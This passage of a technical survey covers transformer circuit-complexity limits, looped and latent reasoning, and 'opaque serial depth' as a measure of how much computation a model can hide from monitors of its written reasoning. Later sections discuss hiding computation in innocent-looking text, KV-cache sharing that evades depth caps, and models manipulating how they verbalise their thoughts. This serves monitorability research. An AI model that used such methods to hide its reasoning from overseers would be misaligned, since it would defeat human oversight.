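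Shan and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that one-pass critics lack serial computation, since larger one-pass transformers are still in TC0. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because the generative critics also had different training, a different output format and information about the actor in their prompts. No one has proved that predicting a language model's success on these problems lies outside TC0, either. A better comparison would be a critic with the same prompt and reinforcement learning that gives its score without writing anything first.

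### A planner that reads one instruction at a time

In ordinary written reasoning, the network has to find what it needs in an ever longer text. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) avoids this with a design called Chain of Computation, which divides the text into numbered blocks, each with one instruction. In each round, a small transformer reads one block and writes new instructions into new blocks, along with any actions for the plan and a pointer to the block it should read next. The process ends when the pointer is −1.

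The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. The player has to move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. An instruction to move n disks expands into three: move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and move the n − 1 disks onto it. Each expansion follows the same simple pattern, but moving 15 disks takes 32,767 moves.

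Futuhi and Sturtevant trained their transformers from scratch. They used 500 random examples of each size from 5 to 40 for BlocksWorld and for the Pancake Puzzle, in which the agent sorts a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part.

| Puzzle | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 50 new problems of each size | 100% |
| BlocksWorld with several starting stacks | The same | 99.89% |
| Pancake Puzzle | The same | 100% |
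| Tower of Hanoi, 1 to 15 disks | 5% of instructions held out of training | 92% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 1 to 15 disks | 35% held out | 70% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 1 to 15 disks | 50% held out | 41% |
| Tower of Hanoi with a stack, 1 to 20 disks | 15% held out | 100% |

Most failures on the Tower of Hanoi were arithmetic errors. The transformer handled the puzzle correctly but miscalculated a pointer when a disk or instruction number had not appeared in training. When Futuhi and Sturtevant separated the arithmetic from the planning, the success rate rose to 100 per cent. The version in the last row needs no pointers because it always takes the top instruction from a stack.

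They also used a stack to run depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backs up, in mazes of up to 31 × 31 cells. The transformer failed in one of 450 searches. Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model about 778 times larger, completed none of the test searches, with or without extended reasoning. Its failure is weak evidence about the effect of its depth, since it often made a mistake on the first step and had not been trained on the format.

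These results show that a small network can carry out very long procedures if each round is simple. In most of the puzzles, the next move is easy to compute, so the results do not show that the network overcame a circuit-complexity limit. In the Pancake Puzzle, a constant-depth circuit can find the largest pancake that is out of place. In the Tower of Hanoi, the disk to move at each step follows the same simple rule as the bit to set in the binary counter. The maze search is closer to a hard case because it resembles following a trail of arrows, which is complete for L.

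### How written reasoning fails

A limit on the number of tokens can bring back the original problem. If an agent may write at most 10,000 tokens whatever the size of the input, a 40-layer network applies at most about 400,000 layers in sequence. That number is constant, so the network is still in TC0 and must fail on large enough instances of any problem outside TC0. Models may also stop before the limit. Futuhi and Sturtevant cite 2025 tests by Shojaee and others in which reasoning models did not reason more as puzzles became harder, and their success fell almost to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included the solution method.

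Long chains also give errors more chances to occur. If each of 20,000 tokens is wrong with probability 0.001, independently, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is about 2 in a billion. To succeed nine times out of ten, the network would have to average no more than about one error per 190,000 tokens.

In a theorem about long chains, Futuhi and Sturtevant allow for recovery from errors. Let ε be the probability of an error in one step and c the highest probability of recovering from one. If the network receives only relevant text, the long-run probability of being wrong is at least 1 − c/(c + ε), which is about 9 per cent when ε = 0.001 and c = 0.01. If irrelevant text accumulates, they find that the error rate per step rises towards that of random guessing, which raises the bound to about 99 per cent for a vocabulary of 1,000. The second result depends on how one models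 attention. In Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, the network always finds the right token in a text of any length, because its precision grows with the length.

The effect of an error depends on the calculation. In circuit evaluation, one wrong bit can reverse the output. Discounted value iteration shrinks errors in every round, so an agent that plans this way can tolerate small numerical mistakes.

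*Reasoning about Reasoning* cites recent work in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning chains get longer. It also cites a 2026 study of mathematical and scientific questions in which longer chains were correlated with lower accuracy. That correlation does not show that longer chains reduce accuracy, since harder questions may produce longer chains.

Finally, training may not find a computation that the network could express. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their constructions do not show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the networks learned from correct chains that people had designed, so they did not have to discover a method. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* reports that networks can in practice learn its constructions for four algorithmic problems.

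Shan and colleagues' results show how much a critic's accuracy can depend on training, even when the architecture stays the same. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a squared error of 0.299 when it reasoned without any training as a critic. Learning from GPT-5's analyses reduced the error to 0.137, close to GPT-5's own 0.129, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.051.

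## Adding computation by looping, more layers or padding

A network can also do extra computation before acting without writing out intermediate steps. Its designers can add blank tokens or layers, repeat the same layers, or let the network carry a hidden state from step to step. Blank tokens add only parallel computation, so a padded fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0. The other methods add sequential steps, and what the network can compute then depends on how fast the number of steps grows with input length.

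### Padding

A transformer processes blank tokens in the same layers as the real ones, so they give it more places to store intermediate results but no more sequential steps.

Suppose the input lists which pairs in a group of 100 people know each other, and the question is whether any three all know one another. Attention compares tokens in pairs, but with a million padding tokens the network can assign one token to each ordered triple and check all the triples in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, generalize this idea using a logic that describes exactly the problems in uniform TC0, with variables that stand for positions in the input. Each of n^k padding tokens represents one assignment of the n input positions to k variables, and each layer evaluates one level of the formula for all assignments. They show that fixed-depth transformers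 with polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, assuming averaging hard attention and numbers of O(log n) bits.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) studies padding in transformers with softmax attention and vectors of length O(log n). At constant precision, polynomially many pause tokens let these transformers compute everything in AC0. Without pause tokens they compute strictly less, at least if each input length has its own network, because circuits whose size is a fixed power of n can simulate the unpadded networks, while some functions in AC0 need larger circuits. At logarithmic precision, padding lets the transformers compute everything in TC0. London and Kanade could not prove that unpadded transformers compute less at this precision, because nobody has proved strong enough lower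 bounds for TC0 circuits.

The two papers make different assumptions, but Svete and colleagues show that most of the differences don't matter with polynomial padding and at least about log n bits in total per token. Under these conditions, softmax and averaging attention are equally powerful, and neither longer vectors nor precision beyond O(log n) bits adds power. Only depth and the choice between constant and growing precision make a large difference.

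Training a network to use padding is harder. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits, and none beat chance at any length when the only label was the final answer. When they added labels for intermediate results, decoders without pause tokens still fell to chance by 100 bits. Networks that could attend to later tokens were nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and decoders with n pause tokens did better still. The decoders without pause tokens were trained on a different kind of intermediate label, so padding may not explain the whole difference. Parity is in TC0, so this experiment concerns how easily a network learns a function, rather than whether the network can compute functions outside TC0.

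### More layers

Adding a fixed number of layers keeps a transformer in TC0 but can greatly increase the input length it handles correctly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize any regular language on inputs of length n. This includes the cup game, where the layers merge the shuffles in pairs. They also show that 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, with n³ padding tokens, can decide whether a route joins two points in a graph with n points.

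| Layers | Shuffles in the cup game | Points in the graph | Padding tokens for that graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 | About 2 million |
| 80 | 262,144 | About 2.1 billion | About 10^28 |

For the cup game, Merrill and Sabharwal give slightly higher limits, 107 and about 440,000, because they leave out the rounding in their formula. They call the limits at 80 layers practically unbounded. For graphs, however, the padding needed becomes impractical at sizes far below the limit set by the number of layers. A million padding tokens are enough for only 100 points.

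Widening the network is a poor substitute for depth. With a fixed number of layers, a network would need more than polynomial width to track five cups through shuffles of every length, unless TC0 = NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested both options by training ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of even permutations of five objects. For each size, they recorded the longest prefix on which the best training run reached 95 per cent accuracy. With vectors of length 512 and 6 to 24 layers, the fitted line was

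layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

By this formula, 12 layers can handle about 55 permutations and 24 layers about 310. With six layers, each doubling of the vector length added only about seven permutations, from roughly 9 at length 128 to 30 at length 1,024. The fits are close, with r² of 0.93 for depth and 0.98 for width, although the width fit uses only four widths.

### How many loops a decision needs

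A looped transformer repeats one block of layers, so its depth can grow with the input length n while its weights stay the same. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that with polynomial padding and about log^d n loops, for any whole number d ≥ 1, transformers solve exactly the problems in uniform TC^d. This class allows threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to log^d n. The union of these classes over all d is NC. Svete and colleagues show that layers with their own weights reach the same classes if a simple program can produce the weights, so in that case looping saves parameters without changing what the network can express.

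Polynomially many loops are enough to solve a P-complete problem, but no fixed power of log n is enough unless NC = P. Xu and Sato (2025) prove in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that a looped transformer can evaluate a circuit of any polynomial depth T in about T loops, if its vectors are long enough to hold the value of every gate. An ordinary program can run polynomially many loops in polynomial time, so this much looping can't solve problems outside P unless each input length has its own specially designed weights.

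For deterministic routes, logarithmically many loops are enough. The derivation here adapts the graph construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* and is not in the paper. In the original network, a token for the pair (i, j) records whether a short enough path joins i to j, and a padding token for (i, k, j) records whether both halves of a path through k exist. To find the cheapest routes among m states, we can instead store D[i,k] + D[k,j] in the padding token, where D[i,j] is the lowest cost found so far from i to j, and store the minimum over k in the pair's token. Each loop squares the cost matrix, so ⌈log₂ m⌉ loops cover all routes, again provided that no cycle of states has a negative total cost.

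With 1,000 states, this takes ten loops and a billion padding tokens. A network could instead keep only the cost from each state to the goal and extend the routes by one step per loop. It would need about a million tokens, one for each pair of states, but up to 999 loops. It would do about a billion additions in total, compared with ten billion for squaring.

### H loops for a horizon of H

When actions have random outcomes, squaring no longer works, but a looped network can still carry out one Bellman update per loop. The following argument is again an elementary derivation rather than a published theorem. Take an MDP written out as a table, with m states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. Starting from zero, loop t computes V_t, the best expected reward with t steps left, from V_(t−1). If every entry of the table has its own token, the loop has three stages:

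1. The token for P(s'|s,a) fetches V_(t−1)(s') and multiplies it by the probability.
2. The token for r(s,a) adds its reward to the m products for that state and action.
3. A token for each state takes the maximum over the A actions.

All three stages are in TC0, so by the padding theorem a fixed block of layers can perform them. After H loops, the network can output the best first action. If the probabilities change from step to step, the table is H times longer and a loop counter selects the right part.

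The construction needs about m²A tokens, roughly as many as the table already contains. The example in the previous section, with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, needs 40,000 tokens for probabilities, 400 for rewards and 100 for states.

Exact answers also require long numbers. If each probability has b bits, every update can add b bits to the values, so after H updates they may reach about Hb bits, or 500 bits when b = 10 and H = 50. The network can either use high-precision numbers or spread the digits over polynomially many padding tokens.

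A nearly optimal policy needs much less precision. If each loop introduces an error of at most δ, the values after t loops are off by at most tδ. Choosing an action with t steps left then costs at most 2tδ, and the loss over the whole episode is at most

2δ(1 + 2 + … + H) = H(H + 1)δ

For H = 50, rounding to 18 binary places keeps the total loss below 0.01.

In a discounted problem, the number of value-iteration updates calculated earlier replaces H. For general finite-horizon problems, Anne Condon's result suggests that no parallel method can finish in far fewer than H rounds.

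### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network performs n sequential updates on an input of length n. How much it can compute depends on the size of its state and the kind of update.

If the state has only O(log n) bits and the update is simple, a program with logarithmic memory can run the network. The problems the network can solve are therefore in L, which contains no P-complete problems unless L = P. Even if L = P, the network cannot tell whether the second half of an n-bit string repeats the first, because that requires remembering n/2 bits.

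A nonlinear network whose state has polynomially many bits can store a circuit and evaluate one level of gates per update. Each blank token after the input triggers another update, which adds a sequential step. With enough blank tokens, the network can solve P-complete problems.

Linear state-space models are more limited. Even if the update matrix can depend freely on the current token, the network can multiply the matrices in pairs, which takes about log n rounds. With exact arithmetic, a fixed number of linear layers is therefore in NC, and adding blank tokens cannot let it solve P-complete problems unless NC = P. The same parallel method also makes linear models fast to train.

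*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which networks had to track a position in a maze while the results of moves were withheld with a probability of 20 per cent. The transformers had vectors of length 256.

| Transformer layers | Accuracy, 32 results withheld | Accuracy, 64 results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.05% | 45.71% |
| 2 | 63.88% | 64.53% |
| 3 | 90.20% | 75.47% |
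| 4 | 93.21% | 82.71% |

A one-layer LSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network, reached 99.17 per cent accuracy with 64 results withheld. The paper leaves this 200,000-step training run out of its comparison for fairness, and part of the LSTM's advantage may come from longer training. The network's accuracy dropped suddenly several times during training before recovering.

### Latent and written reasoning

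A language model can reason step by step without writing the steps out if it feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and others introduced in 2024, works this way. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, far more than a written token.

Xu and Sato compare two latent methods, this kind of reasoning and looping, with chain of thought. Chain of thought evaluates a circuit gate by gate, but a latent network can evaluate all gates at the same depth together, so it needs only about as many steps as the circuit has levels. With log^k n steps, logarithmic precision and polynomially long vectors, both latent methods solve exactly the problems in non-uniform TC^k. Chain of thought with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1), because every log n tokens add at most one constant-depth stage. If the two classes differ,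 as most specialists expect, latent reasoning is strictly stronger at this number of steps.

The comparison agrees with *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), which cites a proof that T loops can simulate T written steps. With polynomially many steps, both methods reach P, so they no longer differ in complexity class.

Xu and Sato also find an advantage for writing. A model that samples its tokens at random can run randomized algorithms, including some that estimate how many solutions a problem has when an exact count is intractable. The latent models they compare it with are deterministic. A looped network could run the same algorithms if some of its padding tokens held random bits, so the advantage comes from randomness rather than from writing.

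A loop takes more computation than writing one token, because it recomputes every token, while writing reuses stored results for all but the new one. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take similar amounts of time, because generating a single token leaves most of a chip's processors idle. Their argument is reasonable for inputs of ordinary length, but not for a network with a billion padding tokens.

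### Loops on mazes and puzzles

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) tests a looped network that had learned to solve 9 × 9 mazes with 30 iterations. The experiment ran the network for 1 to 120 iterations on 32 mazes of each size. The network solved all the 9 × 9 mazes from iteration 25 onwards. On 33 × 33 mazes, which were larger than any in training, accuracy was still rising at iteration 120.

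On average, the network's output for a pixel last changed at iteration 6.2 in the small mazes and 19.7 in the large ones. Logarithmic growth would be much slower, so the network probably spreads information gradually through the maze instead of using the squaring method. Two maze sizes are too few to establish the pattern. Freezing each pixel once its output had settled left the network unable to solve any maze, so pixels remained useful after settling.

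*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) applies looping to reinforcement learning. Its policy repeats a transformer block up to 16 times and stops when its action probabilities barely change between loops. On Boxoban, a collection of 10 × 10 Sokoban puzzles, the policy solved about twice as many puzzles as a transformer with 16 separate blocks and 16 times as many parameters. Sixteen separate blocks can compute anything that 16 repetitions of one block can, so the gap probably reflects how well each network learned. On 20 robot-control tasks, the two performed about equally well on average.

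In the puzzles it solved, the looped policy used more loops when more pushes remained. Rusch and colleagues also prove that stopping early can save a lot of computation. In one family of decision problems, an optimal policy with a variable running time takes, on average, a number of steps proportional to the input length n, while every optimal policy of similar description length with a fixed running time takes more than n² steps. The saving comes from easy states that occur often.

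Their stopping rule could fail on a long chain of dependent steps, because the action probabilities may stay the same until the last step is computed. A cap of 16 loops also keeps the network in TC0, however well it does on 10 × 10 boards.

A network that loops many times is hard to train because gradients have to travel back through the loops. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) studies this on mazes with a single correct answer. Its network runs for 192 steps, but in the standard setting gradients pass through only the last 32. Cutting this to the last 16 lowered accuracy and slowed training at every model size. The number of steps that gradients passed through mattered more than the total number of steps or parameters.

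Loops leave no text for people to read, so polynomially many of them would give a network a large opaque serial depth. Researchers can recover some information with probes, which are small models trained to predict a fact from the hidden vectors. Rusch and colleagues found that probes predicted future optimal pushes better with each loop. London and Kanade think padding poses less risk of hidden reasoning because it helps only with parallel work.

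The results in the following table assume logarithmic precision and polynomial width unless otherwise noted. If each input length can have its own arbitrary weights, P becomes P/poly.

| Method | Class reached | Sequential cost | Ease of training | Can people read the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | TC0 | One pass | Parity required extra labels | No, but it adds no hidden sequential steps |
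| A fixed number of extra layers | TC0, with longer inputs handled correctly | Grows with the number of layers | Worked for permutations with up to 24 layers | Only through probes |
| About log n loops, with padding | TC1, which includes finding routes | About log n loops | Depends on how far back gradients reach | Only through probes |
| A power of log n loops, with padding | NC, over all powers | A power of log n | As above | Only through probes |
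| Polynomially many loops | P | One round per loop, such as H for a horizon of H | Hard if gradients must pass through every loop | Only through probes |
| Nonlinear recurrence | Within L if the state has O(log n) bits; P with a polynomial state and enough blank tokens | One update per token | An LSTM learned maze tracking; updates cannot run in parallel | Only through probes |
| Linear state-space layers | TC0 or more, but within NC | About log n rounds or fewer | Fast, because updates can run in parallel | Only through probes |
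| Continuous latent reasoning | TC^k with log^k n steps; P with polynomially many | One pass per step | Hidden vectors have no ready-made labels | Only through probes |
| Written reasoning, for comparison | P with polynomially many tokens | One pass per token | Worked examples can supply a label for every step | Yes, although the text may not match the computation |

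## Bounding the serial depth of a particular network

Li and colleagues start from the result that transformers without written reasoning are limited to problems in TC0. This limit applies as input length grows without bound. A deployed language model accepts only finitely many inputs, just as ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so the limit does not show that any particular model has to write out its reasoning.

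*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem with opaque serial depth, a measure that applies to a single network. It is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between points that people can read. The measure gives a number, such as 4,490 for one small model, rather than a complexity class.

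### Gates, size and readable points

The definition treats a network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers of a fixed precision. Two kinds of gate count as one step:

- an associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger
- a function of one number made up of smooth (analytic) pieces, such as an exponential or max(0, x)

Adding n numbers with two-input gates takes a tree of ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels, so opaque serial depth grows slowly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal's depth formula is for TC0 circuits, whose gates can have any number of inputs, so the depth it gives does not grow with the length of the text.

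A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has a size polynomial in the number of parameters. The size limit excludes lookup tables, but it hardly matters for today's transformers. For example, Google's Gemma 3 1B accepts up to 32,768 tokens of 18 bits each, so a table of all possible inputs would need about 590,000 levels of two-input gates, far more than the network itself. The limit would matter for a network with a hidden chain of millions of steps, because a table could be shallower than that network.

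"Polynomial" has no definite meaning for a single finite network, so Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) set a cap of 10^26 gates in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values.

Someone then has to decide which points in the computation people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the input tokens and every token the model writes. Finding the shallowest circuit between readable points is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find one as follows:

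1. Start at a readable point and trace the computation backwards.
2. Add the depth of each operation: 1 for a single gate, ⌈log₂ n⌉ for a sum or maximum of n numbers, and 0 for rearranging data.
3. Where several inputs feed an operation, follow the deepest.
4. Stop at the next readable point.
5. Repeat from every readable point and keep the largest total.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

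| Part | Multiply | Add | Apply max(0, x) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Even here, the bound is far above the true minimum depth of 1, because the network's output is a piecewise linear function of one number and the definition allows any such function as a single gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not mention this.

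### Figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for four Gemma 3 models by hand and wrote a program that calculates bounds from a model's code. In the table, T is the number of tokens, and both depths are for the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Formula by hand | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
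| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the 1B model, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens and have depth 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and have depth 151 + 2 log₂ T. With T = 32,768, log₂ T is 15, so the total is

22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 30) + 48 = 4,490

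The remaining 48 levels turn tokens into vectors at the start and score the possible next tokens at the end. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 levels.

Sheffield and colleagues reduced the bound for the same model to 1,954. They packed two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit value, merged successive operations into single gates, and ran normalization in parallel with other work. They also give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens:

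L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. The bounds for this network range from 1,954 to 5,728, so figures for two models are comparable only if they are computed with the same gates and method.

### Recurrence, latent reasoning and memory

The growth rates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues report show how much serial depth depends on the architecture. Here L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors, T the number of tokens and K the number of latent reasoning steps.

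| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Latent reasoning with unreadable vectors | O(KL(log T + log D)) |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | No bound in terms of L, D and T |

A recurrent layer passes its state from token to token without turning it into text, so a hidden chain of computation can run up through L layers and along T tokens. Each step of latent reasoning adds the depth of a full forward pass. With an unreadable memory, the model can compute each stored item from earlier ones, so the depth grows with the number of writes.

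The bound for recurrent networks is too high for linear models such as Mamba. A circuit can combine their updates in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues give them a depth only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer.

The serial depth of a looped model is usually the depth of the repeated block times the number of loops, but some designs allow much longer chains. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (Baert, 2026) considers a model that runs up to ten loops per token but has only five slots for storing each token's results. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's slot, and the next token's first loop can then read the sixth loop's result. Each token can therefore extend the hidden chain by several loops, even if the tokens the model writes are meaningless filler. A cap on loops per token does not bound opaque serial depth unless the design also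 prevents this kind of sharing.

### Why long plans must appear in the text

If Gemma 3 1B writes 1,000 tokens, its longest chain of computation can reach about 1,000 × 4,490, or 4.5 million levels. Its opaque serial depth is still at most 4,490, because each written token is a readable point in the chain. If the model instead fed its hidden vectors back for 1,000 steps, its opaque serial depth would also be about 4.5 million.

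If a plan takes a longer chain of steps than the opaque depth allows, the model must therefore write some of the intermediate results as text. These may appear in a code comment or a request to a software tool rather than in the chain of thought, so a monitor has to read everything the model writes.

Repeated squaring modulo a large number, the task behind time-lock puzzles, illustrates the limit for a single finite network. A 2,048-bit number fills 64 values of 32 bits, and combining 64 values with two-input gates takes at least six levels. Given the serial depth bound of 1,954, Gemma 3 1B could complete at most 325 squarings in one pass if it finished each before starting the next. To complete a thousand this way, it would have to output intermediate results and continue in later passes. This calculation assumes that the model has no shortcut, which nobody has proved.

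Ordinary scaling raises the limit slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning that exceeded 17,000 levels by their count. They expect depth to double every three to four years if past trends continue, while running 1,000 latent steps would multiply it by 1,000 at once.

### What fits into a few thousand levels

A few thousand levels may be enough for every planning problem that arises in practice. In the value-iteration example with 100 states and 4 actions, one update takes ten levels of gates: one to multiply, seven to add 101 numbers and two to find the best of four actions. A depth of 4,490 would allow 449 updates, far more than the horizon of 50 requires. Finding the shortest routes among 1,000 states by repeated matrix squaring takes ten rounds of 11 levels each, or 110 levels.

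These counts do not show that Gemma 3 1B can plan this way. The figure of 4,490 is an upper bound, and the network spends most of those levels on fixed operations such as normalization and multiplication by its weights. At one update per layer, it would perform 26 updates. A model with high opaque depth may therefore still lack a given ability, and one with low opaque depth may still form some important plans without writing them down.

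*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes a related objection from Geoffrey Irving. He has asked experts in circuit complexity about such arguments, and they have so far agreed that a depth bound must be very low to be very useful. The known lower bounds support this view, since 3 log₂ n is only about 60 levels for a million input bits. Nobody can therefore prove that a particular planning task of realistic size needs more than 4,490 levels. The argument that writing is necessary depends on the belief that some tasks have no shallow solution.

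The number of passes a threshold allows also depends on how serial operations are counted. The same essay cites Fabien Roger's proposal to treat a model as relying mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. He estimates that a pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the threshold allows 250 passes. GPT-3 has 96 layers, vectors of length 12,288 and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens. The formula of Sheffield and colleagues gives it a depth of 8,064, so the same threshold would allow only 12 passes.

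Even a small increase in depth could matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports a tentative estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. If that held, doubling the layers would increase that length about sixfold, though repeating the same layers would probably help less than adding new ones.

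This question became practical in September 2026, when The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Baert then gave OpenAI models long chains of simple calculations and disabled their written reasoning. Astra completed chains about four times as long as the next-best model did, and still about three times as long after he changed the operations to make guessing harder.

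Baert concludes that the stated depth is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing. The test was informal and does not establish that Astra's depth is greater than Pachocki stated, since better training could also let a model use the same number of layers more effectively.

### Comparing architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used their program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feedforward networks. Their bound on its serial depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models are likely to have lower depth than dense ones.

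The comparison is weak because the models also differ in size and text length. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and a text of about 128,000 tokens. The number of layers matters much more than the text length, because by the formula for Gemma, shortening the text to 512 tokens removes only 128 levels. The mixture-of-experts model is still shallower per layer, at 146 levels against 235, but its vectors are also shorter.

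Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the same program on Gemma 4 and found the opposite order. The program gave a serial depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for a dense one with 31 billion. The mixture-of-experts code sorts tokens by expert and later restores their order, and the program counts this sorting as serial depth. Engels and colleagues explain that the sorting only improves efficiency and adds no real depth. So neither comparison shows which architecture is deeper.

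Some operations are serial but too simple to support hidden reasoning. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers performs two normalization procedures of about 100 levels each, for a total of about 12,200 levels. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues consider the model's high score a flaw in their measure.

### Whether the text is readable

The argument depends on people being able to understand the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging this by testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and by looking at what training rewarded. Imitating human writing encourages a model to use words in their ordinary sense. Reinforcement learning also rewards text that helps the model solve tasks, and much more reinforcement learning could make the text harder to understand. With enough training,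 a transformer could hide a computation in text that looks innocent.

One can test for hidden content by replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase and checking whether the model does worse. Paraphrases can also hurt a model because they are unlike its training data, so the model needs some retraining before the test.

Readable text may not explain the reasoning either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which repeatedly revises a whole passage and might change "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why it did so.

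The calculated depth can depend more on which intermediate states count as readable than on any detail of the circuit. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model based on Gemma 4, passes both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016 over 48 revisions if people cannot read these intermediate states, but 23,571 if they can. To test which figure is more appropriate, they limited the vectors to information about tokens with a probability of at least 3 per cent. Performance on their benchmarks did not fall, and most of these tokens were the final words, similar words or words from nearby positions. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, though they warn that a model trained differently might have less readable states.

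Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and later training did not turn it into a code for other data. This avoids testing each model, so developers can calculate the depth before training begins. The drawback is that text still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning gradually garbles it.

Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile under different training methods, data or further scaling. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating how they put their thoughts into words. A model can become harder to monitor in this way even if its opaque serial depth does not increase.

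## Testing trained policies for the predicted shortfall

Too few layers, poor training and too little data can all make a one-pass policy choose badly. Circuit complexity predicts only the errors that come from too few layers, so an experiment has to separate those errors from the others. None of the experiments on games, robots and language models described below does this completely, but several rule out at least one of the three causes.

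### A test that changes only the number of steps

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Sudoku. Solving many easy puzzles, whose blanks can be filled in independently, may take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle whose blanks depend on each other, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles. Liu and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to separate inherently serial problems from the rest. They also object that scaling studies usually report computation as a single number, which treats width and depth as interchangeable.

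The following illustrative design, which is not a published experiment, varies only the number of steps. A building has 256 rooms, and an arrow in each room points to another room. The network receives the 256 arrows, a starting room and a number k, and earns a reward of 1 for naming the room k arrows further on. Raising k from 2 to 100 lengthens the trail but not the input, and if every k is equally common in training, long trails are no rarer than short ones. As the number of rooms grows, no fixed-depth transformer can always answer correctly unless TC0 = L, although about log₂ k rounds are enough if each round doubles the number of steps every arrow covers.

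The arrows should form one loop through all 256 rooms. If they point to rooms at random, a trail passes through only about 20 different rooms on average before it repeats, so a large k no longer means a long trail. Even with a single loop, k should not exceed 128, because following 255 arrows forward leads to the same room as following one arrow back.

Circuits can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that 256 AND and OR gates form a chain, and each gate also takes its own random bit as input. An AND gate that receives a 0 outputs 0, and an OR gate that receives a 1 outputs 1, regardless of the earlier gates. On average, the random bit alone fixes the output of half the gates. A network that uses only the last ten gates is therefore right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

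The test should also compare networks that use the same amount of computation in different ways. If we ignore the comparisons between tokens, the computation in a layer is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the square of the vector length. By this measure, the five networks below use about the same total computation on the longest trails.

| Network | Layers | Vector length | Tokens processed | Layers applied in sequence |
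|---|---|---|---|---|
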